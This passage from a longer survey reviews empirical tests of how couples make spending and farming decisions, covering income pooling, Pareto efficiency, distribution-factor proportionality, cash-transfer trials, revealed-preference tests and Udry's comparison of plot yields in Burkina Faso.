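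### Testing efficiency without price changes

Most surveys cover a short period, in which everyone faces much the same prices, but researchers can still test the collective model if they have distribution factors. In *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply*, Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix use the ratio of men to women in the marriage market and the rules on divorce as distribution factors. Either could change how well a wife would do if she left her husband, and therefore how much say she has in the household's decisions.

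A distribution factor can affect purchases only through μ. For any such factor zₖ,

∂qᵢ/∂zₖ = (∂fᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂zₖ)

If one divides the effect of one factor by the effect of another, zₗ, the term for the good cancels out:

(∂qᵢ/∂zₖ)/(∂qᵢ/∂zₗ) = (∂μ/∂zₖ)/(∂μ/∂zₗ)

Good i doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio must be the same for every good. Economists call this distribution-factor proportionality. Suppose that moving £10 a week of income from husbands to wives raises spending on children's clothes by £2 and cuts spending on tobacco by £1. If a divorce law that favours wives raises spending on clothes by £1, then it must cut spending on tobacco by 50p. If it cuts tobacco spending by £1 instead, the prediction fails, perhaps because the couples are inefficient or because the law or the income changed something other than power.

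The test needs at least two distribution factors and two goods. It works whether the goods are shared or private, whether or not one spouse's consumption affects the other, and whether or not the couple produces some goods at home. Bourguignon and colleagues prove that, without price variation, proportionality is all that efficiency implies about distribution factors. They also give a second version of the test. If spending on tobacco always falls as wives gain income, then among couples with the same tastes, total budget and divorce law, a researcher can infer how much power the wife has from the amount spent on tobacco. Once the researcher has used tobacco spending to account for the wife's power, knowing the divorce law should not help predict spending on clothes.

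Fernández (2023), in *Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?*, applies both versions to 1,130 observations of Dutch couples, and considers the version that holds one purchase fixed more powerful. He assumes that how conscientious or self-confident each spouse is affects their tastes, and that the difference between the spouses in these traits affects how much say each has. He doesn't reject efficiency on this basis. But the assumption is questionable, because a difference in personality could also affect tastes. A sociable woman with a shy husband, for example, may spend more on going out alone because he would rather stay at home.

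Income from work raises a similar difficulty. A wife may earn more than her husband because she likes her job, in which case her share of the couple's income reflects her tastes as well as her power. So researchers have looked for variables that couples don't choose, such as changes in pension rules.

Proportionality also connects distribution factors with the response to prices. The numbers aᵢ in the Slutsky matrix measure how purchases change when the wife gains power, whatever the reason. So if a reform of divorce law leads couples to buy more clothes and less tobacco, any departure from Slutsky symmetry must come from changes in purchases in the same proportions. Browning and colleagues find this surprising, since it ties the effects of ordinary price changes to those of divorce laws and the ratio of men to women. A researcher with data on both prices and distribution factors can test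 efficiency more strictly than with data on either alone.

Even so, a household that passes may not be efficient. Bourguignon and colleagues prove that there is always a pair of utility functions that would make the observed purchases efficient, but these may not be the spouses' actual ones. And according to Chiappori and Mazzocco, Chiappori and Jesse Naidoo have shown that couples who pay for different shared goods without cooperating also satisfy proportionality. If she always pays for the heating and he always pays for the car, a distribution factor can affect what they buy only by changing how they divide their money. This division is a single number, just as μ is, so the ratios are the same for every good even when the couple also has private spending and buys too little of what it shares.

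## Evidence against a single household utility function

Testing proportionality requires at least two distribution factors, but one is enough to test the unitary model. Most researchers have used the division of income between spouses as that factor, and have therefore tested income pooling.

### Unearned income in Brazil and elsewhere

The easiest comparison, between wives who earn a lot and wives who earn little, can't rule out a single utility function for each couple. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, object that earnings partly result from the household's own decisions. A couple in which both spouses work long hours may eat out more because neither has time to cook, not because the wife's pay gives her more say. Couples with different earnings patterns may also have had different tastes all along.

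*Intra-Household Resource Allocation* (Thomas, 1990) used unearned income instead. The data came from a 1974–1975 survey of nearly 55,000 Brazilian households. Interviewers asked each person separately about income from pensions, rents, investments and gifts. They also recorded what the household ate over seven days and measured everyone's height and weight. Thomas estimated how the mother's and the father's unearned income each affected the family's intake of calories and protein, the number of children, the share of children who survived, and the height and weight of children under eight.

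Thomas found that in Brazil, income in the mother's hands improved the family's health more than income in the father's. For child survival, the effect was almost twenty times as large. The exact ratio probably means little, since a ratio that big can arise when the smaller effect is close to zero. But Thomas rejected the hypothesis that the two effects are equal. He had thought the unitary model might fit Brazil, because many husbands there might have dictated what the household did.

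But unearned income is not assigned at random. Thomas assumes that it is unrelated to a household's tastes, but he accepts that it probably reflects past decisions about work. It may also reflect who married whom. In her lecture slides *Testing Household Models*, Duflo (2008) points out that a person's income is related to the kind of spouse they were able to marry. If women with money of their own tend to marry men who care more about children, their children will be healthier even in families that pool all their income.

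Errors in the data are another possible explanation. Suppose families pool their income, but the survey records fathers' unearned income less accurately than mothers'. The father's income will then seem to matter less than it does. If the errors halve its apparent effect on calories, they should also halve its apparent effect on child survival, so the ratio of the mother's effect to the father's should be the same for every outcome. Thomas could not reject the hypothesis that the ratios were equal, so bad records might explain his main result. But he also found that mothers' income did more for the nutrition of daughters and fathers' income more for that of sons. Errors of this kind wouldn't explain that, because they should shrink the father's apparent effect on sons and daughters in the same proportion.

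Results from other countries vary. According to Thomas, T. Paul Schultz found that in Thailand a woman's own unearned income reduced her chance of taking a paid job more than her husband's unearned income did. However, Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney could not reject pooling in American data on hours of work. In *Collective Household Models*, Vermeulen (2000) lists several more rejections of pooling and concludes that the evidence against it is strong.

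Lancaster and Ray (2000), in *Tests of Income Pooling on Household Budget Data*, found more mixed evidence among 8,106 Australian households. They separated pensions from other unearned income and tried to allow for the possibility that tastes affect both. In their estimates, more unearned income for women raised food's share of the budget and lowered housing's, while more for men did the reverse. Pooling held for some goods but not for others, and it looked less likely among old people than among the young. A single failure is enough to reject the unitary model, but a researcher who tests many goods should expect some tests to fail by chance.

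### When British mothers began to receive child benefit

The introduction of British child benefit avoids several of these problems because families did not choose it. Lundberg and her co-authors used the Family Expenditure Survey to compare what families bought before and after the change in the late 1970s. They found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at about the time mothers began to receive the money. They looked at clothing because it is one of the few purchases that ordinary surveys record separately for men, women and children.

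Julie Hotchkiss raised a serious objection in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources? Further Evidence* (2005). Couples without children receive no child benefit, so the reform should not have changed what they bought, but Hotchkiss found that their spending had also shifted towards women's clothing. Something else, perhaps fashion or the growing number of women in paid work, could have caused the shift in both groups. The comparison cannot show whether the same is true of children's clothing, because childless couples buy so little of it.

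Household-level records covering a wide range of goods support the original conclusion. In families with children, spending changed in ways that suggest mothers and children gained at fathers' expense, and there was no similar change among married couples without children. The dispute over the childless couples therefore seems to depend on the choice of data and goods.

Besides changing the recipient, the reform put the word "child" in the payment's name. Peter Kooreman found in *The Labeling Effect of a Child Benefit System* (2000) that Dutch families spent more of an extra guilder on children's clothing if it came from child benefit than if it came from other income. People who respond to labels this way don't treat all money alike, but a single parent could do the same, so the response isn't evidence of conflict between spouses. A label could explain why British families bought more children's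 clothes even if fathers and mothers had the same priorities, but it less easily explains why mothers bought more clothes for themselves.

### Pensions for grandmothers and grandfathers in South Africa

At the end of apartheid, the South African government extended old-age pensions to the black population. In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) asked whether a pension helped young children more when a woman received it. In 1993 the pension was 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, subject to a loose means test. More than a quarter of black children under five lived with a pensioner.

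A survey of 9,000 households in 1993 had measured young children's height and weight. Duflo used the pension's age limits rather than comparing children who lived with pensioners to other children, because those who lived with pensioners tended to come from poorer families. Only 16% of women aged 55 to 59 received a pension, compared with 77% of those aged 60 and over. If the pension itself matters, a girl whose grandmother is 61 should be better nourished than a similar girl whose grandmother is 58.

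Duflo first looked at weight for height, which responds quickly when a child starts to eat better. Girls who lived with a woman old enough to qualify for a pension scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than those who lived with a woman slightly too young. Some eligible women had no pension and some younger ones had one, so Duflo scaled this figure up and estimated that receiving the money raised girls' scores by 1.19 standard deviations. She found no significant effect on boys, and no significant effect of men's pensions on either sex. The money seemed to help most when it went to the mother's mother.

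Duflo then used height for age, which reflects a child's nutrition since birth. Most of the pension expansion was recent, so older children had done much of their early growing before it. Children in eligible households were shorter for their age than other children, and Duflo checked whether this gap was smaller among younger children. For girls in households where a woman received the pension, the gap was 1.16 standard deviations smaller among the younger ones, close to the first estimate.

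Income pooling predicts that men's and women's pensions have equal effects. The evidence against this prediction is weaker than the point estimates alone suggest. Duflo's estimate of the effect of men's pensions on girls' weight for height is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.74. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.5 to 1.4, which includes the estimate for women's pensions.

The pension may also have changed who lived with whom. Hamoudi and Thomas, in *Endogenous Coresidence and Program Incidence*, found that people who received it became more likely to live with shorter, less educated adults. A pension can't reduce an adult's height or past schooling, so different relatives must have been living with the pensioners. Duflo made her second comparison partly because she recognized that such moves could bias the first. But the second could also be biased if the families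 who moved in differed in how well their younger and older children had grown.

*The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation* uses a later South African survey that interviewed the same people four times, and compares each person before and after a pension began. It reports some evidence that female pension recipients favour girls and male recipients favour boys, much as Thomas found for parents in Brazil. But the effect on children's weight for height depended on the choice of statistical model.

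Even if Duflo's estimates are right, they are weak evidence about married couples. The households with an eligible woman had more than ten members on average, and in two-thirds of cases the child's father lived elsewhere. A three-generation household could lack a single utility function even if every couple in it had one.

### Trials that chose the recipient at random

In her slides, Duflo describes the ideal experiment as an unexpected, permanent transfer that starts after marriage and goes at random to the husband or the wife. Such a trial was then under way in Morocco, and Najy Benhassine, Duflo and colleagues reported its results in *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (2015). Poor rural families received a small payment that the government described as help with their children's education. School attendance rose considerably, but it made almost no difference whether the mother or the father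 received the money.

In *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor* (2016), Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro studied large, unconditional transfers from the charity GiveDirectly to poor households in western Kenya. Among couples, either the husband or the wife was chosen at random to receive the money. They found few differences between households where the husband received it and those where the wife did, but with only a few hundred such couples, they could have missed moderate ones.

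Two other trials did find differences. Alex Armand, Orazio Attanasio, Pedro Carneiro and Valérie Lechene (2020), in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Conditional Cash Transfers on Household Expenditures*, studied payments in North Macedonia to poor families whose children attended secondary school. The payments went to mothers in some municipalities and to fathers in others, again chosen at random. Paying mothers rather than fathers raised the share of spending on food by about 4 to 5%.

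*Evidence from a Randomized Evaluation of the Household Welfare Impacts of Conditional and Unconditional Cash Transfers Given to Mothers or Fathers* (2016), by Richard Akresh, Damien de Walque and Harounan Kazianga, reports a trial in Burkina Faso. Paying mothers did not lead to significantly better health or schooling for children. There was some evidence that paying fathers improved young children's health, especially in years of poor rainfall. Families also invested more in livestock, cash crops and housing when the father received the money. These results count against pooling as much as the Macedonian result does, but they contradict the common belief that children always do better when the mother is paid.

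The trials that found little difference are consistent with the unitary model, but they don't establish it. In Morocco, both parents may have wanted their children in school, or may have felt obliged to spend the money on its intended purpose. If spouses agree on an outcome, shifting power between them doesn't change it. A small payment might also not shift power at all, or the recipient might hand the money to the other spouse. If we give most weight to the randomized trials, who receives the money sometimes matters, but less reliably than the studies of Brazil and South Africa suggest.

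### Price responses, with single people as the control

Economists had repeatedly found that household purchases violated the Slutsky conditions, but according to Vermeulen, many blamed the data or the formulas used to estimate demand rather than the theory. Browning and Chiappori tried to separate these explanations by running the same test on people who live alone.

They used a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. Their formula, a version of the almost ideal demand system, makes the share of the budget spent on each good depend on prices and total spending. They calculated the compensated responses to prices from the estimates and tested whether those responses were symmetric.

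| | Number of households | p-value for Slutsky symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Single women | 2,173 | 74.7% |
| Single men | 2,044 | 29.7% |
| Couples | 2,428 | 0.05% |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a departure from symmetry at least as large as the one in the data if symmetry were true. It is about 1 in 2,000 for couples and 3 in 4 for single women. The samples are of similar size, so symmetry wasn't rejected for couples merely because the researchers had more data on them. A fault in the data or the formula is also an unlikely explanation, unless it affects only couples.

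Vermeulen also cites work by Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix that rejects symmetry for hours of work. In the unitary model, a compensated rise of £1 an hour in the wife's wage must change the husband's hours by exactly as much as the same rise in his wage changes hers.

Browning and Chiappori note that the Schwarz criterion, a common way to choose between statistical models, would favour the unitary model. The criterion weighs a model's fit against a penalty for each free parameter, and the penalty grows with the sample size. With 2,428 couples, dropping symmetry is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by about 7.8 points for each equation that symmetry imposes. A test with eight goods would involve 21 equations, so the fit would have to improve by about 164 points, whereas an improvement of 49 points is enough for a p-value of 0.05%.

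So the evidence that couples depart from symmetry can be strong even when the departure is small. Someone who wants a simple formula to predict what couples buy might reasonably keep treating each couple as one person. The low p-value matters more to someone who wants to know whether couples really have a single utility function, because such a function would rule out even a small departure.

Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, casts some doubt on the comparison with single people by testing whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. He uses surveys from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain that follow the same households over time, excluding households with children. For each household, he takes three goods in three periods and records which period's bundle the household could have afforded at another period's prices. This sorts single people into 64 possible types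 and couples into 512.

Hubner then checks whether a couple's actual purchases would still be efficient if the husband had the preferences that a particular single man revealed and the wife had those of a particular single woman. Of the about 2.1 million ways to combine a type of couple, a type of single man and a type of single woman, only 2,996 meet this requirement. If single and partnered people have the same preferences, some mixture of those 2,996 combinations should reproduce how common each type is in the survey.

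In the Dutch survey of 605 couples and 463 single people, no mixture came close enough, and the p-value was below 0.1%. The result held for all age groups without a college education, but only for the middle-aged among people with one. The evidence was weaker elsewhere. In Russia, where Hubner had to use dairy, bread and meat, only two of ten combinations of years gave a p-value below 5%. Some of the Spanish tests also rejected the hypothesis, but none had more than 15 single people. The results were mixed when he used goods that couples share, such as housing and energy.

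The test doesn't follow the same people before and after they marry or separate, so a rejection could mean that living with a partner changes people's tastes, or that people with certain tastes are more likely to find a partner. Either would be a problem for researchers who use single people's purchases to infer what each spouse wants, but it matters less for the Canadian comparison. If everyone who marries starts to like restaurants more, a couple with a single utility function should still satisfy symmetry as long as their new tastes are stable, so the couples' failure would still need an explanation. But if married and single people differ, the formula may also fit one group better than the other, which the comparison was supposed to rule out.

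Hubner's figures also show that people who live alone don't always act as if they maximized one utility function. Of the 463 single people in the Dutch survey, 83 made purchases over the three years that no fixed utility function could explain. In Russia almost everyone passed, perhaps because prices varied too little for the test to detect many violations. The tests don't allow for recording errors or changes in taste, such as a new hobby, so an 18% failure rate isn't very surprising. But it suggests that some couples would fail a strict test even if they never disagreed.

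### Different households, or one household at different times

Most of these studies compare different households, so they may be weak evidence about whether any one household has a single utility function. Imagine two couples, each with savings that pay £10 a week in interest. In the first, the wife has always had more say and the savings are in her name. In the second, both are true of the husband. If wives care more about children's clothes, the first couple will buy more of them, and a survey will show that money in the wife's hands goes with more spending on children. Yet if both couples moved their savings to the other spouse's account, what they buy need not change, because each couple could have a fixed Pareto weight and therefore its own fixed utility function.

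The same difficulty can affect tests of symmetry. Suppose that every household satisfies the Slutsky conditions but that tastes differ. Write E for an average over households that face the same prices and have the same budget. A researcher who can't observe each household's tastes estimates average demand, and calculates

Sᵢⱼ = E[∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ] + E[qⱼ] E[∂qᵢ/∂x]

Each household's own compensated response, sᵢⱼ, contains the product of qⱼ and ∂qᵢ/∂x. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, so

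Sᵢⱼ = E[sᵢⱼ] − Cov(qⱼ, ∂qᵢ/∂x)

The second term, unlike the first, need not be symmetric. Suppose households that buy a lot of petrol tend to spend extra money on restaurant meals, while those that eat out a lot do not tend to spend extra money on petrol. The estimated responses would then violate symmetry even if each household's own responses satisfied it.

The covariances also balance out if each household spends a fixed share of its budget on each good, like the couples in the earlier food example, even when those shares differ between households. The results for single people suggest that differences in taste have little effect on symmetry in the Canadian data. But couples may also differ in how much say the wife has, and these differences might contribute to the failure of symmetry even if no couple's weight ever changed.

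A randomized trial avoids the problem of the two couples with savings because random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in tastes and habits. If families buy more food when the mother is paid, at least some of them would have bought less had the father been paid. This contradicts the unitary model as Chiappori and Mazzocco define it. But a Macedonian family in which the mother always received the payments may have applied the same weights every month. Under the looser definition that Browning and colleagues prefer, that family could still have had a single utility function while the payments lasted.

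The British reform comes closer to showing that existing households changed, since it moved money between spouses who were already married. The survey covered different households each year, so it can't show how any one family's spending changed. But most parents surveyed just after the reform must have been together before it. If the change in spending was real and the reform caused it, some of those couples probably bought different things because the wife now received the money.

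Only a panel, a survey that returns to the same households, can directly show change within a household. Hubner's three surveys are panels, but he uses them to compare couples with single people, not to study couples whose income moved from one spouse to the other. The South African panel comes closest, because it records who makes a household's decisions before and after a pension starts. *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation* finds that decision-making shifts when someone starts to receive a pension, and shifts more when that person is a woman. This is evidence that power can move within a household, but it relies on people's own reports of their decisions, and the study's evidence on what happened to children was less robust.

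## Evidence that household spending is efficient, and how strong the tests are

A couple's spending can be efficient even if it doesn't maximize a single utility function. Browning and Chiappori tested for efficiency with the Canadian couples whose purchases had violated Slutsky symmetry. They could not reject SR1, the weaker condition that efficiency implies for two decision makers. They also used the spouses' relative ages and relative earnings as distribution factors, and could not reject proportionality, which requires the effects of two such factors to have the same ratio for every good.

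Both results come from the same survey, and the rejection of symmetry shows that the data were not too noisy to reject anything. But SR1 is easier to satisfy because, with eight goods, it imposes 10 equations, while symmetry imposes 21. The couples' departures from symmetry may also have been small. A departure violates SR1 only if part of it falls outside the pattern that a shift in power would produce, and that part would be even harder to detect than the whole departure.

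Most other studies test only proportionality, because that test doesn't require price changes. *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family* (Naidoo, 2014) lists eleven studies of consumption and hours of work that failed to reject efficiency. All eleven tested proportionality, and only the Canadian one also tested SR1.

In one of the earliest studies, from 1993, François Bourguignon, Browning, Chiappori and Valérie Lechene examined what French households spent on goods including clothing, food, health care, cosmetics and books. They measured the spouses' power by their relative income from sources other than work. Two later studies used Mexican data from a period when the government was giving cash to poor families. Gustavo Bobonis (2009) looked at clothing, schooling and food, and used rainfall and the spouses' relative unearned income as measures of power. Orazio Attanasio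 and Lechene (2014) looked at five groups of food, and used relative unearned income and the relative size and wealth of each spouse's extended family.

Some of these variables may affect spending in ways other than by shifting power. Rainfall may change the price of food in the village, and rich relatives may invite the couple to dinner. Such side effects would usually make an efficient household fail the test, so they can't easily explain why the households passed, but a test too insensitive to detect inefficiency could.

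### Testing efficiency without a formula for utility

The Canadian results depend on an assumed formula for demand. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) avoids that assumption by using a revealed preference test, which compares only what a household bought with what it could have bought instead.

A household fails the test for a single utility function if its choices contradict each other, like those of the couple with the heating and the car, who in each month could have bought the other month's bundle for less. The contradiction can also involve a longer chain of choices, as when a household chooses a over b, b over c, and then c when a was cheaper.

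A couple passes the test for efficiency if two people with stable preferences could have agreed to all the purchases. Suppose a couple has £30 a month for heating, food and clothes. Each month one of the three costs £3 a unit and the others cost £1, and the couple spends everything on ten units of the expensive one.

In the heating month, when heating is expensive, ten units of food would have cost only £10. If both spouses liked the food month at least as much as the heating month, they could have bought the ten units of food and used the remaining £20 to make both of them better off. So if their choice was efficient, at least one of them prefers the heating month. But in the food month they could have bought ten units of heating for £10, so by the same reasoning at least one of them prefers the food month. As there are only two spouses, they must disagree about this pair of months, and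 the same argument applies to every other pair. The spouses therefore rank the three months in opposite orders.

One month is then in the middle of both spouses' rankings. Suppose it is the food month, and that the wife prefers the heating month to it and the husband prefers the clothes month. In the food month, the couple could have bought ten units of heating and ten of clothes for £20 in total, and shared them out as they did in the other months. As long as neither spouse minds having more, both would have been better off, so they wasted money whatever their tastes.

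The conditions that Cherchye and colleagues check imply that a couple can fail only if, at some point, it could have afforded two of its other bundles at once. Suppose the couple's bundles are listed in any order, and the wife prefers those nearer the top while the husband prefers those nearer the bottom. Switching from the chosen bundle to any single other bundle would then have made one spouse worse off, and only a combination of two bundles could have suited both better. If the couple's budget stays about the same, two of its other bundles will usually cost about twice what it has, so it is unlikely to fail unless relative prices change a great deal.

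### Russian couples and random shoppers

Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to data from a Russian survey that revisited the same homes. Their sample was 148 couples and 108 people living alone, all employed and without children at home. The data covered each household's purchases for one week in each of eight years between 1994 and 2003, which they sorted into 21 goods such as bread, tobacco, car fuel and rent. They tested each household separately, so differences in taste between households could not make a household fail.

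Each of the 108 single people made purchases that one utility function could explain. Of the 148 couples, 31 did not, but all 148 passed the general test for efficiency.

To see how often random spending would pass the test, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which households spent the same budgets at random but were about as likely as the real ones to buy none of a particular good. On average, 12.6% of the random couples failed the test for a single utility function, which would be about 19 out of 148. The real couples failed more often. If random single people fail about as often as random couples, about 14 of the 108 real single people would have failed had they spent at random, but none did. This makes the contrast between couples and single people quite convincing, even though most random spending passes the test.

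The researchers simulated stricter versions of the efficiency test, in which each spouse always controls at least a certain share of the budget, but not the general test itself. To pass the 40% version, for example, a couple's purchases had to fit two people with stable preferences who split the money 40–60 or 60–40 each year. At 50% the split can't change, so the test is the same as the one for a single utility function. At 0%, one spouse decides everything each year, but which spouse decides can change from year to year.

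| Minimum share for each spouse | Real couples who failed, out of 148 | Random couples who failed, on average | Random samples in which at least one couple failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 12.6% | 100% |
| 49% | 16 | 10.2% | 100% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.1% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.2% | 96.3% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.3% | 38.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

Any couple that passes the 0% version also passes the general test. The general test therefore rejects at most one in 2,000 random couples, and in at least 92.5% of the random samples all 148 couples would have passed it. The Russian couples would all have passed if they had all been efficient, but they would very probably also have all passed if they had shopped at random, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

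Cherchye and colleagues argue for looking at the sample as a whole, because they count a model as rejected if even one household fails. By that standard, the 40% version is a serious test. At least one couple failed in 96.3% of the random samples, and none of the real couples did. This is good evidence that the 148 couples weren't all shopping at random, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. If half had shopped at random and the other half had been efficient, the chance that nobody failed would still be roughly one in five.

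They also ran a version of the test that lets the split change only when a single utility function stops fitting the couple's purchases. With no minimum share, every real couple still passed, and the proportion of random couples who failed rose to 10.4%. But this version allows no change for the 117 couples whose purchases already fitted one utility function, so for them it is the same as the unitary test. These couples probably account for nearly all of the extra power. For the other 31 couples, whose efficiency is in question, the test allows a change wherever their purchases first require one.

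Random shopping is an odd alternative to test efficiency against, since hardly anyone thinks that couples choose their groceries at random. An inefficient couple is more likely to be two sensible people who each look after their own interests and so spend too little on what they share. A test could be good at detecting random shopping and still miss such couples.

### A wasteful couple that passes the proportionality test

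Naidoo concluded that the usual tests often can't detect waste of this kind. An invented example, based on one of his, shows why. A couple has £100 to spend on heating, which they share, and on things that only one of them uses. Each spends their own money without consulting the other. The woman spends 60% of hers on heating. The man likes a warm house too, and would spend 30% of his money on heating if he lived alone, but she already buys enough that he prefers to contribute nothing.

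| | Heating | Her own things | His own things |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has £50, he has £50 | £30 | £20 | £50 |
| She has £60, he has £40 | £36 | £24 | £40 |

This is wasteful because, with the logarithmic utility functions from the earlier examples, both would prefer the first row to be £35 of heating, £17.50 for her and £47.50 for him.

Yet the couple passes the test. Moving £10 from him to her raises spending on heating by £6 and on her own things by £4, and lowers spending on his things by £10. If another distribution factor, such as a change in who collects the rent on a flat they own, moves £5 from him to her, the effect on every good is half as large: £3, £2 and −£5. Her share of the money has the same role here as the Pareto weight has in an efficient couple.

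A second couple, who spend efficiently, would buy what the table shows if the husband didn't care about heating and the wife's Pareto weight were 0.5 in the first row and 0.6 in the second. Someone who saw only these purchases could not tell whether the husband was free-riding or didn't care about heating.

Naidoo proves that this holds beyond the example. Without price changes, a class of spending patterns satisfies proportionality and, over some range of incomes and distribution factors, fits both an efficient couple and one that doesn't cooperate. Within that range, any test that never rejects an efficient couple will therefore fail to reject some inefficient ones.

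Price changes may not reliably distinguish cooperation from free-riding either. Couples who don't cooperate generally violate SR1, but Naidoo cites a theorem by Lechene and Preston that they satisfy it if the things they share don't affect how they choose among their private goods. For example, the temperature of the house wouldn't affect how each spouse divided private spending between clothes and restaurant meals. So even the Canadian result, the only one of the eleven that used price changes, might not rule out free-riding.

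Better data could settle whether household spending is efficient. The invented couple spends £30 on heating if he has all the money and £60 if she does, but only £25 when her share is between about 17% and 42%, because each then relies partly on the other's contribution. An efficient couple with the same tastes would never spend less than £30. Naidoo shows that, under some further assumptions about tastes, an efficient couple spends least on what it shares when one spouse has no power, whereas an uncooperative couple does so when both have money. To test for this difference, researchers would need to know how each couple's money is divided, which goods are shared and which belong to each spouse. They would also need some couples in which one spouse has nearly all the money.

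### Can distribution factors reject efficiency at all?

Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2017), in *Is Consumption Efficiency Within Households Falsifiable?*, think some households pass efficiency tests because researchers test only part of what efficiency implies. If a household is efficient and every factor works through one Pareto weight, spending on each good must respond to all the factors or to none. A two-person household would fail this check if the wife's income affected spending on food but not alcohol, while a divorce law affected spending on alcohol but not food. Researchers often skip this check and only compare the ratios of the factors' effects across goods. But when a factor has no clear effect on a good, the ratio for that good is so uncertain that a test will rarely find it different from the others.

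They give an example from a 1999 survey in rural Burkina Faso, with the wife's share of income and the length of the marriage as distribution factors. Among 392 households with one wife, the usual test of proportionality gave a p-value of 13.5%, so it didn't reject efficiency. However, the ratios were so imprecise that they couldn't reject all of them being zero either. They then tested directly whether both factors could work through a single weight, and rejected this with a p-value of 0.01%. They also rejected efficiency among 117 households with two wives, where efficiency allows two independent weights.

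Dauphin and her colleagues applied the all-or-none rule to ten studies published as evidence of efficiency. Only four passed, including the French and Canadian ones, and four failed, including both Mexican ones. In the other two, no distribution factor had a significant effect, so there was no evidence against the unitary model.

This review probably overstates the case against efficiency, because it relies on which effects were statistically significant. If a divorce law changes power only slightly, its effect on clothing may be significant and its effect on food may not, even if both effects are real and in the proportion efficiency predicts. The single-weight test in Burkina Faso avoids this problem, but it depends on having the right distribution factors. The survey inferred each spouse's income from what he or she spent, so the measure of a wife's power came partly from the purchases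 it was supposed to explain. Couples who have been married for thirty years may also have different tastes from newlyweds, for reasons unrelated to power.

The Burkinabé households' failure of the single-weight test is evidence against both the efficient model and Naidoo's free-rider model, unless the distribution factors are flawed or somebody else, perhaps a grandparent, has a say in what the household buys. If all the factors worked through the wife's share of the money, an uncooperative couple would pass the test just as an efficient one does.

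### The case for efficiency after these criticisms

Proportionality can't distinguish efficient couples from uncooperative ones, but other conditions might. In *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, Chiappori and Naidoo show that uncooperative couples must also satisfy conditions that efficient couples usually violate.

Suppose that in a group of couples with the same tastes, the wife alone pays for the heating. If two of these couples buy the same amount of heating, the two wives must have the same amount of money. So if one couple spends £20 a week more in total, the £20 belongs to the husband and goes on his own things. Efficient couples don't have to follow this rule, because a richer couple in which the wife has less say might buy the same amount of heating and still spend more on both spouses.

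Researchers can therefore try to reject free-riding instead of efficiency. Finding a group of couples that satisfied proportionality but broke the further conditions would be much better evidence for efficiency than another failure to reject it. Researchers would need to know at least one good that the couples share, and the result would rule out only the waste from spouses paying separately for shared goods.

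Researchers can also estimate models of both efficient and inefficient behaviour and see which fits better. According to Naidoo, Daniela Del Boca and Christopher Flinn did this in 2012 with American data on paid work and housework, and found that more than three-quarters of couples behaved efficiently, at least at a single point in time. This is more informative than merely failing to reject efficiency, because it compares efficiency with a specific alternative. But the estimate depends on assumptions about tastes and how housework gets done, and it implies that a substantial minority of couples wasted something.

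Naidoo has some sympathy with the view that waste is unlikely to persist in a long marriage, but points out that a marriage can last without being efficient, because a couple who buy too little of the goods they share may still both be better off than they would be apart.

Most of the spending data are compatible with efficiency but don't establish it. The test on the Russian couples could not have ruled out efficiency or many other explanations. Efficiency has somewhat more support among the French and Canadian households, because the distribution factors had visible effects that formed the predicted pattern, but free-riding could have produced that pattern too. Many researchers still take efficiency as a starting point. For instance, Gauthier (2024), in *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, assumes it to estimate how Dutch parents' time and money affect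 their children's welfare.

Naidoo suggests that economists might learn more from what households produce than from what they buy. If a family could have grown more on the same land with the same work, it was inefficient, whatever its members' tastes. He also lists twenty studies of decisions within families. Leaving aside those about efficiency over time, only two reject efficiency outright, and both examine how African farming households use their land.

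## Households that waste resources

Farm output allows a more direct test of efficiency than spending does, because a family can divide any extra harvest so that everyone gains. The test compares plots that different family members control.

Suppose a husband and wife each control a plot of the same size and quality, and both plant millet. Each extra hour of weeding adds less to the harvest than the hour before. If the family puts 300 hours into his plot and 100 into hers, the last hour on his adds less than one more hour on hers would, so moving some work to her plot would raise the total. Write G(N) for the harvest from a plot with N hours of work. The total, G(N₁) + G(N₂), is highest when

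G′(N₁) = G′(N₂)

Since the plots are identical, this means they get equal hours of work and produce equal yields, no matter who controls which plot or who has more power. A powerful husband can take a larger share of the harvest, but his power gives him no reason to reduce the total.

### Women's and men's plots in Burkina Faso

*Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1995) used this test on a survey of 150 households in six villages. Fieldworkers visited about every ten days over three growing seasons, from 1981 to 1983, and recorded the work, manure and harvest on each of 4,655 plots. The household head controlled some plots, and his wives and other adults controlled their own. More than half the time, the head and at least one wife planted the same crop in the same year.

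Udry compared plots that the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year, and adjusted for size, soil, position on the slope and distance from home. Yields on women's plots were lower than on men's by over 30% of the average yield. The gap was 47% for white sorghum and 26% for vegetable crops, in which women specialized. When Udry assumed a particular formula for how land and work produce a harvest, the overall gap was about 20%. On a simple average, women's plots produced more per hectare than men's, but that average doesn't account for crop or plot size. Women grew different crops, and their plots were about a tenth of a hectare, against three-quarters for men's. Small plots yielded more per hectare whoever farmed them.

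The household put less labor and manure into the women's plots. Men and children worked far fewer hours per hectare on them, and the women's own extra hours fell far short of making up the difference. Nearly all the manure went on men's plots, although each additional load does less good than the one before. Male household heads also had higher yields than the other men in their households, who were mostly their sons.

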